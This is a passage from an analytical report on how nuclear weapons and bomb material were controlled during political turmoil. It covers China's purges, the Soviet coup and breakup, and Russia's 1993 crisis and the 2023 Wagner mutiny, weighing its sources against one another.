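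Lin may simply have been doing his job. Zhao notes that in 1969 Mao himself led the drafting of a directive ordering the army to prepare for an early, large-scale and nuclear war, so Lin, as defence minister, could claim to be carrying out Mao's policy when he then raised the alert level. Stokes suggests that the idea of Lin taking control of the nuclear weapons may have disturbed Mao, but he gives no evidence that Lin tried.

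The episode shows the limits of what 22 Base could do. Keeping warheads away from missile crews is a good defence against Red Guards or a rebellious regiment, but much less so against a defence minister, whose orders soldiers are trained to obey. The contest between Mao and Lin ended in September 1971, when Lin died in a plane crash in Mongolia.

### Purges since 2023

China's high command has been through another large purge in recent years, this time without street fighting. In July 2023 Xi Jinping replaced the two top officers of the Rocket Force, the successor to the Second Artillery. The removals then reached the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026) cites a count of more than 100 senior officers removed since 2022, and reports that only two of the commission's seven seats are still filled, one of them by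 Xi. The most senior officer removed is Zhang Youxia, the commission's first-ranking vice-chairman. The Party expelled him in September 2026 together with Liu Zhenli, the former chief of the joint staff, and accused both men of corruption, disloyalty and forming "cliques and factions", according to Mint's *China expels 2 top generals ‘disloyal’ to CCP*. Τραφαλής (2026), in *Κίνα*, a report for HuffPost Greece, relays an allegation that one of the generals leaked nuclear weapons data to the United States, but this is unproven and isn't among the charges that Mint lists. The purge is broad turmoil, but it isn't severe turmoil unless evidence emerges that the accused generals organised an armed challenge. In 1967 a regional commander could threaten to seize a nuclear site and expect Mao to listen, whereas Xi has dismissed most of his high command without any reported resistance, which suggests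 that his control over the armed forces is firm, at least for now.

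## The Soviet Union, 1990–1992: armed unrest, a coup and a breakup

Control of the Soviet nuclear arsenal came under strain three times between January 1990 and mid-1992: during the unrest in Baku, during the August 1991 coup, and after the state dissolved that December.

Sokov regards Baku and the breakup as the closest calls. Tobey (2012), in *Comments on the Russia Case*, agrees that the authorities very nearly lost effective control. The evidence is uneven. Prosecutors questioned the officers who looked after Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev's Cheget, or launch console, but much of the Baku story comes from anonymous sources.

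### Baku, January 1990

In Azerbaijan, then a Soviet republic, the opposition gathered in the Popular Front, a loose movement whose formal leaders did not fully control its members. The Soviet army moved into Baku, the republic's capital, on 19 January and took the city the next day. Over a hundred people died in the street fighting, according to UCDP's *Russia (Soviet Union): Azerbaijan*, an entry in a Swedish database of armed conflicts. A week later the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, told reporters that the Front had mobilised 40,000 armed men and had planned to take over the republic's government on the day the troops arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). Yazov had a motive to exaggerate because he was defending a bloody operation.

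Sokov collects three reports of attempts on nuclear weapons:

- Mikhail Khodarenok, a Russian journalist, wrote in 2004 that nationalists attacked an air-defence unit near Baku that looked after nuclear weapons. They captured its commander and exchanged fire with his men, but the unit held out because it had already dug trenches. Nobody has independently confirmed this.
- Leslie and Andrew Cockburn, in a 1997 book, describe a 24-hour fight at a naval base at Zuh, where the navy supposedly kept nuclear torpedoes. Sokov is unsure that there were any, because the Soviet navy had no major enemy fleet to fight in the Caspian. This may also be Khodarenok's attack under another name.
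- An anonymous participant told Sokov about a standoff at a military airfield near Baku.

At least three Tu-22M3 medium bombers had come to the airfield to fly nuclear weapons to Russia. They were loaded with the weapons and ready to leave when a crowd, mostly women, children and old men, got through the perimeter and stood on the runway. The base then heard that trucks or buses full of armed men were on their way. The captain of the first bomber decided to use the aircraft's cannon. The gunner fired into the concrete close to the aircraft and gradually raised his aim, moving the line of fire towards the crowd. The people scattered, and the bombers took off one after another. Sokolski writes in the volume's preface that shots were fired at a Russian crowd rushing the plane, but Sokov writes in his chapter that the people were blocking a runway in Azerbaijan and the crew fired to frighten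 them away.

Sokov heard this story in the summer of 1991, and a source from a different agency confirmed its outline that autumn, so it has better support than the other two reports. Some of the detail is still doubtful. The witness claimed that the cannon dug a trench half a metre deep in solid concrete, which would have seriously obstructed loaded bombers unless it lay outside their path.

The attackers' aims are also uncertain. Personnel at the airfield were sure somebody was trying to seize the nuclear weapons, and the Cockburns report that a radical nationalist, Nimet Panakhov, promised at a rally to take control of them. But an armed movement could also attack a military base to get rifles. The number of nuclear units in Azerbaijan is unclear too, since Sokov took his figure of four from Wikipedia. The safest conclusion is that the army flew nuclear weapons out of Azerbaijan in a hurry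 while people tried to stop the planes.

### The withdrawal of tactical weapons

The weapons in Azerbaijan were tactical, meant for use in battle. Tactical weapons worried outsiders more than long-range missiles because they were small, numerous and widely scattered. *With all the Turmoil in the Soviet Union are Moscow's Nukes Safe*, a commentary from the Association of the United States Army, put the number with Soviet army and navy units at 15,000 and warned that many might lack the controls found on strategic weapons.

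According to Sokov, the trouble in Baku set off a secret withdrawal of tactical weapons from almost all the republics. The withdrawal lasted through 1990 and probably into early 1991. He believes that by that spring tactical weapons remained only in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, the four republics that also had strategic weapons.

The National Security Archive (2021), a research group at George Washington University, dates the withdrawal later. It places tactical weapons in 14 of the 15 republics in 1991 and credits their removal to the disarmament offers that Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush exchanged that autumn. Sokov's dates have better support. Bruce Blair told a congressional committee in July 1991, before the coup, that Moscow had quietly emptied the depots in the restive republics, starting in 1990 and more or less finishing during the Gulf War (Los Angeles Times,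 *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms*, 1991). The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) also dates the withdrawal to 1990 and early 1991.

Soviet officers also told the Los Angeles Times that elite units now guarded the tactical depots, with paratroopers and assault helicopters ready to seal off any area that was attacked. They said Yazov had authorised soldiers to open fire on attackers. The newspaper added that attacks on installations in the Caucasus had become increasingly common before dropping off, which gives the Baku reports some indirect support.

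The weapons went mainly to central storage sites, which had stronger defences than the depots beside military units. But the army chose destinations almost at random, often picking whichever site was nearest or had space. Some sites held more warheads than their safety limits allowed, a problem that lasted about 15 years. Sokov's military contacts also told him that the bookkeeping was often poor. The withdrawal made it much harder for a crowd or a militia to get hold of a warhead, but the government became less likely to notice if one was missing.

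### Gorbachev without his console

In August 1991 Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros in Crimea. He planned to sign a treaty on 20 August that would give the republics more autonomy. His vice-president, prime minister, defence minister and the chairman of the KGB security service were among those who formed an Emergency Committee to stop him.

The best evidence about the Cheget, the president's nuclear briefcase, is the testimony in a book by the two prosecutors who handled the case against the plotters. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates that testimony. Three officers at a time looked after the Cheget in a guest house about 100 metres from Gorbachev's house. They answered only to the president, but KGB guards decided who could come and go.

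At 4.32 p.m. on 18 August their equipment showed that its lines had gone dead. General Valentin Varennikov, who commanded the ground forces and had joined the plot, told the senior duty officer, Vladimir Kirillov, that this was as it should be, that it would last 24 hours and that Gorbachev knew about it. Kirillov kept asking the guards what was going on, and the head of the president's security told him it was none of his business. The relief crew were staying in a nearby town without a radio, television or telephone. They learned of the coup only the next morning, when a KGB border guard turned them away from the gate and gave them a transistor radio.

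Viktor Boldyrev ran the General Staff unit responsible for the president's link to the nuclear forces. On the morning of 19 August, his duty officer told him that a rockslide had cut the cable. Boldyrev had already heard about the Emergency Committee on the radio and guessed that the rockslide was a cover story. His superior ordered him to bring the console to Moscow. Sokov writes that Boldyrev flew to Foros to fetch it, but according to the testimony he gave the orders by telephone. The crew left the dacha by two in the afternoon and flew to Moscow that evening in Gorbachev's plane, with the console's memory wiped.

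Sokov calculates that Gorbachev was without control for about 73 hours, until 21 August. According to the Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*, written in 1992, he regained the link only in the early hours of 22 August, after returning to Moscow, which makes it closer to 80 hours. On 2 September the American senator Sam Nunn asked him whether he had kept control of the nuclear weapons during the coup. Gorbachev replied "Absolutely," according to the National Security Archive, but the testimony shows that he had not.

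### What the plotters could order

With the president's console out of service, the other two became much more important. They belonged to Yazov and to Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff. Sokov believes that whoever held them could raise the alert level and, if the early-warning system registered an attack, order retaliation. He does not know whether the holders could have launched missiles without such a warning.

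The people closest to the system disagreed about whether the strategic forces could launch without the president. Boldyrev testified that nobody could command the forces through the system once the president's terminal was disconnected. Igor Maleshenko, an aide to Gorbachev, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the country could not have retaliated for three days. But Valentin Stepankov, one of the two prosecutors, concluded from the officers' evidence that a launch had never required the president's approval. Tsypkin also cites Yuri Maslyukov, who supervised the Soviet defence industry, as saying that the General Staff could retaliate on its own.

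The Moscow Times distinguishes between two kinds of code, which may reconcile the two accounts. The president's console sends authorising codes, which tell the military that it may fire. The generals control separate enabling codes, which make the missiles ready to fire. Boldyrev could therefore have been right that the normal system had stopped working, and Stepankov right that the generals could manage without it.

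Soon after the coup, Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had made the consoles harmless himself by changing the codes and shutting the politicians out. He had a motive to say this, since people suspected him of helping the plotters. Sokov doubts Moiseyev's claim that he never used the launch system, because somebody raised the alert level on 19 August and probably needed the system to do it.

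### The alert of 19 August

The order came that morning, as the Emergency Committee announced that it had taken power. The highest stage of the alert lasted only a few hours. Sokov relies mainly on two witnesses for what happened at the bases. Igor Kudrin, who commanded a strategic submarine, recalled in 2011 that all the Northern Fleet's strategic submarines went on alert, which meant that even those in port were ready to fire. A navigator from an air base near Khabarovsk, in the Far East, said that crews from the weapons store loaded nuclear bombs onto his regiment's Su-24M aircraft, for the first time he could remember. The airmen received envelopes with arming codes and targets, and had to be ready to take off within an hour of an order. An hour later, the requirement eased to four hours.

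Sokov infers from these accounts that the whole Soviet arsenal was on alert. He also argues that the plotters could bypass the service commanders, since the air force's commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, openly opposed the coup but did not prevent the loading. Two men's memories are weak evidence for these conclusions, especially since the navigator's account comes from a blog post published twenty years later.

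Tsypkin's account is more reassuring. He cites well-informed sources who say the commanders of the missile forces, navy and air force agreed to block any orders from the plotters to the strategic nuclear forces. He adds that operators in Moscow switched off the two remaining consoles after Gorbachev's vanished. Gennady Yanaev, the vice-president and the committee's nominal leader, apparently never received a console. He was drunk throughout the coup, and the responsible officers were in no hurry to activate one for him.

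Both accounts could be partly true. The alert began on the morning of 19 August, and the crew did not remove Gorbachev's console from Foros until that afternoon, so the commanders and operators may have acted after the alert had started. The aircraft at Khabarovsk also carried tactical weapons, which the agreement Tsypkin describes did not cover. But he treats the technical barriers as almost impassable, which is hard to accept if the plotters had already put submarines on alert.

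Three men were enough to take control of the nuclear forces from the president. The KGB chairman could isolate him while the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff took over the forces. Gorbachev and Yeltsin later tried to make it harder to isolate a president. In September 1991 Gorbachev took the job of guarding the leaders away from the KGB, and in December Yeltsin put government communications under a separate agency. As far as Sokov and Tsypkin know, nobody changed the nuclear command system.

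### Four states and one launch console

The failed coup strengthened the republics and weakened Moscow. In September 1991 Bush announced cuts in American tactical weapons and proposed that both countries scrap land-based missiles with several warheads. He wanted to help the Soviet leadership bring its arsenal back to Russia, and the missile proposal would have cleared Kazakhstan of these missiles. Two senior Soviet scientists urged Gorbachev to take the opportunity, but Foreign Ministry experts thought it was politically impossible because Ukraine refused to let weapons on its territory be moved without its consent. The Soviet government had secretly emptied depots across the country in 1990, but it no longer believed it could decide where its weapons went.

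US officials disagreed about how much this mattered. James Baker, the secretary of state, feared a war like Yugoslavia's. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, saw a benefit in several republics sharing command of the strategic weapons, because it might reduce the size of any attack on the United States. There were over 3,000 strategic weapons in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to the National Security Archive.

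Gorbachev resigned on 25 December and handed his nuclear console to Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president. The new states had agreed to put the strategic weapons under a joint military command headed by Shaposhnikov. Yeltsin was supposed to consult the leaders of the other three states where the weapons were based before using them, but they could not stop him. Stanislav Shushkevich, the leader of Belarus, said later that the four leaders used the special telephone for these consultations only once, to check that it worked.

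For a few months the joint command formally answered to all the new states, but in practice none of them controlled it. Shaposhnikov and his chief of staff had inherited the two military consoles. A member of the Russian parliament complained that military spending in the first quarter of 1992 ran 60 to 65 per cent over budget and that the command expected legislators to approve it blindly. In January an assembly of officers demanded that the leaders of all the new states appear before it. In February a spokesman for its organising committee threatened that the military would take matters into its own hands if the leaders ignored its demands.

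Western intelligence agencies lost track of the third console after the coup and later traced it to the Defence Ministry, according to Time's *Where Is the Football*. Sokov writes that by March 1992, officials who reported only to Yeltsin held all the consoles.

### Ukraine's steps towards its own arsenal

Ukraine's parliament declared in October 1991 that nuclear weapons were on Ukrainian territory only temporarily. It also wanted a say over their use and insisted that they be eliminated. That autumn a research centre in Ukraine's new military command studied whether the country could keep them as a deterrent against Russia.

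The study found that the strategic missiles were almost useless for this purpose because they could not hit anything closer than the Urals, so Moscow was too close to hit. They were also all aimed at the United States. Ukraine could probably have taken over the controls, and experts in the Soviet missile forces thought this would take just nine months. But it would also have needed to maintain the weapons and eventually make new ones, at enormous cost, and the researchers advised against it. Some of the main authors worked at a huge missile factory that depended on contracts with Russia, so they had some stake in the decision, but senior missile officers later gave the government similar advice.

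Sokov also reports an unconfirmed story from employees of the missile factory. They said that in December 1991 a physics institute in Kharkiv asked a Russian weapons laboratory for the manuals needed to maintain and refurbish nuclear weapons. By their account, the laboratory treated this as a routine request and sent the manuals, because nobody there yet thought of Ukraine as a foreign country. If the story is true, an institute in a newly independent country obtained nuclear weapons information from Russia without stealing it.

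The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported in January that Ukraine and Belarus had promised to send all their tactical nuclear weapons to Russia by 1 July. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, gives an estimate of 2,800 to 4,200 for Ukraine alone. President Leonid Kravchuk stopped Ukraine's shipments on 23 February but did not announce this until March. Ukraine officially complained that Russia had not let it monitor the destruction of the weapons, while officials in Moscow suspected that Kravchuk was testing how Russia and the United States would react if he kept them. Russia and Ukraine signed an agreement in March that set up joint checks, and the last tactical weapons left in May.

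Meanwhile, the officers in charge of the strategic forces were choosing sides. In mid-February about half the officers of a bomber division at Uzin swore allegiance to Ukraine. The division's commander, General Mikhail Bashkirov, said he refused an order that month to move all the heavy bombers to Russia. On 5 April Kravchuk placed the strategic forces in Ukraine under his defence minister's administrative command, and by the end of the month officers in every strategic unit had taken the oath to Ukraine.

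This gave Ukraine operational control of missiles and bombers but not of the warheads. The warheads belonged to the 12th Main Directorate of the defence ministry in Moscow, which kept them apart from the units that would fire them, much as 22 Base did in China. In May 1992 the staff of two of its storage units at Ukrainian air bases swore allegiance to Ukraine as well, and the staff of the remaining stores had done the same by 1993. Ukraine then had custody of nuclear warheads but still lacked the codes to arm them. The directorate had reportedly erased the targeting data for the warheads on air-launched cruise missiles before the staff changed sides. Rumours persisted that Ukrainian specialists were trying to bypass the codes.

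It is debatable whether this was a leak, because the new holder was a recognised state and the guards had never abandoned their posts. For the government in Moscow, though, a separate storage organisation proved a limited safeguard. It could keep warheads from a mutinous missile unit only while its own staff agreed about which state they served.

### Belarus, Kazakhstan and the return to Russia

Belarus was at first eager to give up its nuclear weapons. But in April 1992 its defence minister began asking the West for compensation and security guarantees, and Shushkevich told military commanders that he felt more confident having nuclear weapons. Sokov thinks they were mostly following Ukraine's example, and Belarus did little more than make statements.

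President Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan waited to see what Ukraine would get. In May he pointed out that Russia and China, his large neighbours, had nuclear weapons and that people in both countries claimed Kazakh land. He then tried to keep the strategic missiles as part of a Russian base. Yeltsin signed a joint statement to that effect without telling his staff, and Russia withdrew it after the United States objected.

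Ownership of the weapons in the three countries remained uncertain until at least May 1992, when their governments signed the Lisbon Protocol and committed to giving them up. Withdrawals continued until 1996. Sokov gives the United States much of the credit for the disarmament. American officials made clear they would judge the new states largely by whether they joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as countries without nuclear weapons, and they had money to offer. The new governments had also promised to disarm while they were seeking independence, which made it awkward to change their minds. Kazakhstan had none of the industry needed to maintain the weapons, and Ukraine had only part of it.

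American pressure probably mattered most in Ukraine, where the technical obstacles were smallest. Sokov notes that the United States was unusually dominant in 1992, and warns that if a nuclear power broke up while rival patrons were competing to support its successor states, several of those states could keep weapons.

### The missing suitcase bombs

In 1997 Alexander Lebed, a retired general who had briefly run Russia's Security Council the year before, claimed that dozens of portable nuclear devices were missing. He had heard in 1996 that separatists in Chechnya had some, and had set up a commission under his assistant, Vladimir Denisov, to investigate. Lebed said the commission found only 48 of 132 devices. He later changed the total several times, and finally said it was between 100 and 500.

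Denisov said more specifically that his team could find the devices already in Russia by 1991, but not those due to arrive from other republics in 1992. This is plausible, since the 1992 withdrawals were hasty and the records were poor. Sokov thinks the explanation is probably innocent: the army put weapons from the other republics in the first available store and failed to record them properly.

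The later evidence favours the innocent explanation. According to a study by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research group, the directorate in Moscow kept full control of the weapons in Belarus and Kazakhstan, and after March 1992 Russian and Ukrainian officials checked the serial number of each warhead leaving Ukraine. In 2001 the directorate's chief said that Russia had eliminated all its portable devices. In 2004 Denisov announced that the commission had matched the records to actual weapons. He did not say how the commission had accounted for dismantled warheads, but Sokov thinks it most likely compared the directorate's records with those of the dismantlement plants.

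The directorate's chief would have wanted to reassure people in any case. Denisov is a better witness because he worked for Lebed and had helped to start the alarm. A thief also could not have kept such a device working for long without expert maintenance. No credible evidence has emerged that any warhead went missing, but apparently nobody had tried to check the records against the weapons before 1996, so for about four years the Russian government could not have shown that its count was right.

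### Thefts of bomb material

In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an employee of the Luch research and production plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU), one of the two materials that can fuel a nuclear bomb. He had read in the press that the uranium was valuable, and inflation had made his salary almost worthless.

Smirnov took 50 to 70 grams at a time, often while his co-workers were out smoking, so he made between 20 and 30 thefts over about five months. The plant's accounts allowed for some natural loss during production, and each theft fell within that margin. The gates had no radiation detectors, and the guards did not search staff. He kept the uranium in a jar on his balcony. In October he set off for Moscow to look for a buyer. At the railway station he ran into three friends just as police were arresting them for something else, and the police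 searched him too.

The Soviet system for guarding uranium was built to stop foreign spies. An ordinary thief had no one to sell uranium to inside the country and could not easily leave. By 1992 he could travel and had read that buyers existed, but the guarding and record-keeping had not changed.

Bunn, in *Beyond Crises*, another chapter of the same volume, reproduces a list of 18 incidents between 1993 and 2007 that governments confirmed to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Fifteen involved deliberate theft or smuggling, and five of those involved less than a gram. The largest amounts were these:

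| Date | Place | Material |
|---|---|---|
| May 1993 | Vilnius, Lithuania | 150 g HEU |
| March 1994 | St Petersburg, Russia | 2.972 kg HEU |
| August 1994 | Munich airport, Germany | 363.4 g plutonium |
| December 1994 | Prague, Czech Republic | 2.73 kg HEU |
| June 1995 | Moscow, Russia | 1.7 kg HEU |
| June 2003 | Sadahlo, Georgia | about 170 g HEU |

The two men arrested in Russia had stolen the uranium from nuclear facilities. The list does not give the origin of the material found in Munich or Prague. It also omits Smirnov's theft and two 1993 thefts from Russian naval sites, because the governments concerned never confirmed them to the agency. Bunn counts about 20 well-documented cases in all. The true number could be much higher, since undetected thefts are not counted and Smirnov was caught only by chance.

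Bunn argues that the known thefts did not happen in the midst of political turmoil, and blames complacency about security instead. None of them happened during the coup or the violence in Baku, but Smirnov began stealing a few months after the Soviet Union dissolved, while the new states were still arguing over who owned its weapons. Sokov attributes the thefts more to the economic transition than to the political crisis. In 1992 the two were closely connected, because the government that introduced the new economy was also struggling to pay and supervise its staff. A forecaster who stopped counting leaks when the fighting or the coup ended would miss most of those that the Soviet collapse allowed.

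### Nunn–Lugar

Gorbachev's answer about the coup did not reassure Nunn. Back in Washington, he worked with Senator Richard Lugar on a programme to help the Soviet Union secure and dismantle its weapons, and Bush signed it into law in December 1991. The programme, officially called Cooperative Threat Reduction, helped pay to remove nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, and to help Russia meet its obligations under the START I arms treaty. Related American programmes paid for better security around bomb material.

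The programme came too late to explain the 1990 withdrawals, and it could have had little effect on the tactical weapons that left Ukraine by May 1992. Sokov considers American aid critical in persuading Ukraine to give up the strategic weapons, and says it made their withdrawal safer, faster and more orderly.

Progress with bomb material was slower. Russia built new control systems with foreign help, but the work took many years, and material remained vulnerable in the meantime. All the confirmed seizures of more than a kilogram date from 1994 and 1995. Better security and a recovering economy may have reduced large thefts after that, or smugglers may have become more careful.

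Some of what thieves took in the 1990s may still be for sale. Sokov suspects the uranium seized in Georgia in 2006 was a sample from a larger batch, stolen years earlier and hidden until a buyer appeared. In 2011 police in Moldova arrested six people with 4.4 grams of weapons-grade uranium. The smugglers claimed they could get nine kilograms and asked $31 million for it. According to Bunn, the case seems to have involved a real buyer, who was still at large.

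## Russia, 1993 and 2023: fighting in Moscow and the Wagner mutiny

Armed groups have twice tried to force a change in the leadership in Moscow since Russia inherited the Soviet nuclear arsenal. In October 1993, supporters of the parliament fought President Boris Yeltsin's forces in the city. In June 2023, the Wagner mercenary group sent an armed convoy towards Moscow. Both crises count as severe turmoil, and in both, the armed groups reportedly came close to part of the nuclear system.

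### Two governments in one city

On 21 September 1993 Yeltsin dissolved a parliament that had been blocking his reforms, though he had no legal power to do so. The deputies refused to leave their building, the White House. Yeltsin's vice-president, Alexander Rutskoi, joined them and named a rival defence minister. A week later the Interior Ministry ringed the building with barricades and razor wire, according to The Moscow Times' *Crisis Chronology*.

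On Sunday 3 October more than 10,000 demonstrators broke through the police lines. Rutskoi ordered his men to seize the mayor's office and the television centre at Ostankino. Yeltsin had gone to his country house for the weekend and got back to the Kremlin by helicopter only at 6.15 that evening.

Part of the crowd went to the Defence Ministry, and accounts differ on what it did there. Tertrais, in his introduction to Sokolski and Tertrais, writes that militarised squads attacked the General Staff building, which houses Russia's nuclear command centre. His only source is *War Scare*, a 1999 book by Peter Pry. Louis Sell, then the acting number two at the American embassy, recalled thirty years later that the crowd shouted for the army to join it and made a few "half-hearted efforts" to get in before drifting away. The Los Angeles Times' *Eruption of Violence Points Up Disarray at the Kremlin*,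 published within the week, describes rebels with automatic weapons who lit campfires outside and waited for an order to move in, which never came.

The two accounts from the time or from people who lived through the crisis are probably closer to the truth than "attacked". But the building was badly defended. A deputy minister told Sell that the guards gave him a rifle and posted him at an entrance with some senior officers. The building was nearly deserted, and for some time the police did not respond to calls for help.

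### The launch consoles

Sell says two of Russia's three launch consoles were kept in that building. The third normally travelled with Yeltsin, but neither Sell nor Tertrais says where it was that Sunday.

A crowd that captured the two consoles would have had little chance of firing anything. *Prospects for Unsanctioned Use of Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a CIA assessment that leaked to the Washington Times, judged that the General Staff held all the codes for unlocking the weapons, so rioters would have needed help from officers. Disrupting the system might have been easier. Time had reported in 1992 that Yeltsin's console worked only with a second one. If that was still true, losing the ministry's consoles could have left the president unable to give an order through the normal channel.

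It is also unclear how long the ministry had held both of them. Tertrais, again relying on Pry, writes that in July 1993 Defence Minister Pavel Grachev abruptly took the console of Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the commander of the joint forces of the former Soviet states. That conflicts with Sokov's account, in which Yeltsin's officials held every console by March 1992.

Tertrais also lists an episode from November 1995. Yeltsin had a heart attack, and his security chief, General Alexander Korzhakov, reportedly took his console illegally and remarked, "Whoever has the button has the power." Pry's book is the only source for this too, so it remains unconfirmed.

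### How the army chose

The generals had the codes and two of the consoles, so which president they backed mattered more than the crowd outside. The defence ministry's leadership at first stayed neutral, by a unanimous vote on 22 September. In a poll three days later, 80 per cent of the servicemen questioned wanted the military to stay out of the dispute. On the Friday before the fighting, the ministry sent thousands of soldiers from the elite units around Moscow to help harvest potatoes, beets and cabbage.

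Yeltsin telephoned Grachev several times on Sunday evening and got evasive answers. The General Staff began deliberating at 7.30. By ten o'clock, after telephoning regional commanders across Russia, it had decided to back Yeltsin, according to a Russian military analyst cited by the Los Angeles Times. Other analysts told the newspaper that Rutskoi had pushed the generals towards this decision by appointing a hard-line paratroop general as rival defence minister, which they saw as an attempt to divide their loyalty. The attack on Ostankino then allowed them to support Yeltsin in the name of public order.

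Even so, they were slow to act. Yeltsin went to the ministry in the early hours of Monday with his prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin. Yeltsin's memoirs, quoted in *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995), an American study, describe "a heavy, morose silence" when Chernomyrdin asked for suggestions. One of the presidential guards finally proposed a plan for storming the White House.

Grachev said in an interview with Aven and Kokh, in *The Army and the Putsch of 1993*, that he asked for a written order and that Yeltsin promised one but never sent it. Yeltsin wrote in his memoirs that he had an aide prepare one. Grachev had good reason to want the order in writing, because officers who backed the 1991 coup had ended in disgrace. That morning he had a tank fire at the White House, and 1,300 soldiers surrounded it. Nearly 200 people died in the two days of fighting.

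Few soldiers changed sides. A colonel who commanded an air-defence missile regiment near Podolsk set out for the White House with 18 of his men, and a junior officer left Noginsk with 18 conscripts in a truck. The authorities stopped both groups before they arrived.

The loyalty of the most senior officers was more doubtful. According to early reports, Mikhail Kolesnikov, the chief of the General Staff, was working with Yeltsin's opponents, and his post entitled him to one of the consoles. Grachev acknowledged that some of his generals had been in contact with the White House, but said he had authorised it to calm the situation. He told Aven and Kokh that he had been certain of his senior commanders because he had appointed his friends. Two of the friends he named, the heads of the air force and the ground forces, were among five generals whom others accused of helping the parliament or keeping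 in touch with it. Grachev also said that some commanders around the country were waiting to see who won.

The CIA warned in its assessment three years later that a severe political crisis could split the General Staff or the nuclear commands. That did not happen in 1993, perhaps partly because the telephone poll let the commanders move together. But the poll also meant that for several hours a group of officers was deciding who their commander-in-chief was. Robert Farley, an American political scientist, writes in 19FortyFive's *What Happens When a Nuclear Weapons State Faces a Coup* that Yeltsin kept control of the arsenal throughout. This is right in that nobody is known to have taken a weapon or a console from his side. But the generals would not send him a regiment that Sunday evening, so it is less clear that they would have carried out a nuclear order from him.

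### The Wagner march

In 2023 the challenge came from Wagner, a private army that had been fighting for Russia in Ukraine. On the evening of 23 June its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, accused the Defence Ministry of attacking his men and announced that he would march against the ministry's leaders. He wanted to remove the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, whose posts gave them two of the three nuclear launch consoles.

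By Saturday morning his fighters held the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, in southern Russia, and a convoy was driving north towards Moscow. President Vladimir Putin called the mutiny treason. Prigozhin ended it that evening after Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, intervened. Prigozhin said his men had come within 200 kilometres of the capital.

A smaller column of 75 vehicles had meanwhile left the main convoy and turned east. Reuters traced its route using interviews with residents and videos whose locations its reporters could identify. The Moscow Times' *Wagner Neared Russian Nuclear Base During Rebellion* (2023) summarises the results. The column's last identifiable location was Talovaya, a town in the Voronezh region, where a Russian military helicopter was shot down. Its closest known approach to Voronezh-45, a nuclear weapons store, was 110 kilometres.

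Kyrylo Budanov, who headed Ukraine's military intelligence, told Reuters that some of the fighters reached the base and wanted to get backpack-sized Soviet-era nuclear devices to "raise the stakes" in the mutiny. He said they failed only because "the doors of the storage were closed".

Little evidence supports this. Budanov offered none, and his country was at war with Russia, so he had a motive to make the Russian government look as if it had nearly lost its weapons. Kyiv Post reports that a Kremlin insider with military ties confirmed parts of the story, but the insider is unnamed, which makes the account hard to assess. One resident told Reuters that the fighters stayed in Talovaya until Sunday and then went back south. Budanov could still be right if a small party drove on while the rest waited. However, Inquirer's *Wagner fighters neared Russian nuclear base during revolt* reports that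 the videos stop about 100 kilometres short of the base, and Reuters could not establish what happened after that.

The White House said it could not corroborate Budanov's claim. Its spokesperson added that Washington had seen no sign of danger to nuclear weapons or materials at any stage of the mutiny, as the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, reported the following week. That statement is consistent with a column coming near the base, but not with Washington having seen the column as a threat to the warheads. The detour is well documented, but an attempt on the store is not, and mutineers might turn off a main road for other reasons, such as avoiding a roadblock.

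### What a column at the gate would have faced

If Wagner's men had reached Voronezh-45, they would first have met guards from the 12th Main Directorate, the same organisation whose storage staff in Ukraine switched allegiance in 1992 and 1993. The staff in Ukraine had to choose between two recognised governments. The guards in 2023 would not have had that excuse, because Putin was still in office and had publicly condemned the mutiny. They might still have refused to fire on fellow Russians, depending on the officer at the gate.

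The storage bunkers were behind the guards, and by Budanov's own account, the doors were enough to stop the fighters. Few foreigners have seen the inside of such a site. The American general Eugene Habiger visited one in the late 1990s and believed he was the first non-Russian to do so, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Security of the Russian Nukes*.

A group that got through the doors would still have had to make a weapon work. Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, wrote in the Taipei Times in November 2023 that most Russian tactical weapons are stored unassembled and have digital locks that prevent detonation, though he made an exception for gravity bombs. He added that thieves could carry a weapon away by truck, boat or aircraft, but would need help from the directorate's specialists to put it on a missile.

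The 1996 CIA assessment estimated that people who had a Russian nuclear weapon could probably get around its locks within days or weeks, depending on the type. That delay is worryingly short for a civil war, but the Wagner mutiny lasted only about a day. The estimate is also old, and Russia may have improved its locks since then.

The backpack devices may not have been there, since the directorate's chief said in 2001 that Russia had got rid of them. But the Federation of American Scientists notes that the US State Department still listed nuclear mines in Russia's "active" stockpile in 2023. The department had earlier counted warheads awaiting dismantlement as part of that stockpile, so the mines could be unmaintained leftovers from the Cold War that might be useless as bombs.

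It could still have been useful to Prigozhin. He was trying to force Putin to dismiss two men, and a video of his fighters beside an open bunker might have frightened the government into bargaining. The locks would not have prevented that kind of threat, so the only barriers to it were the guards and the doors.

### What outsiders could see

In 1993 the fighting took place in front of foreign diplomats and the world's press. The White House was about 200 yards from the American embassy, and reporters were inside both the Kremlin and the parliament. The officers commanding the assault followed it partly on CNN. Within days, newspapers could publish an almost hour-by-hour account of the crisis.

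In 2023 fewer reporters were on the spot than in 1993, but many more people had cameras. Anyone with an internet connection could follow the convoy while it stayed near towns and main roads, but they lost track of it in the countryside, where Russia keeps its warheads.

Public information about the nuclear forces was poor in both cases. During one of Yeltsin's political crises, President Bill Clinton said that the United States was watching closely and had "no reason to be concerned" about command and control, according to TIME's *The Threat That Lingers*. The White House said much the same in 2023. These assurances probably drew on intelligence the public has never seen, and they may well be correct. But American officials had a reason to sound calm, and in 1993 they were openly supporting Yeltsin. The American ambassador, Thomas Pickering, believed the United States had "no choice" but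 to do so, the National Security Archive reports.

### The next struggle for power

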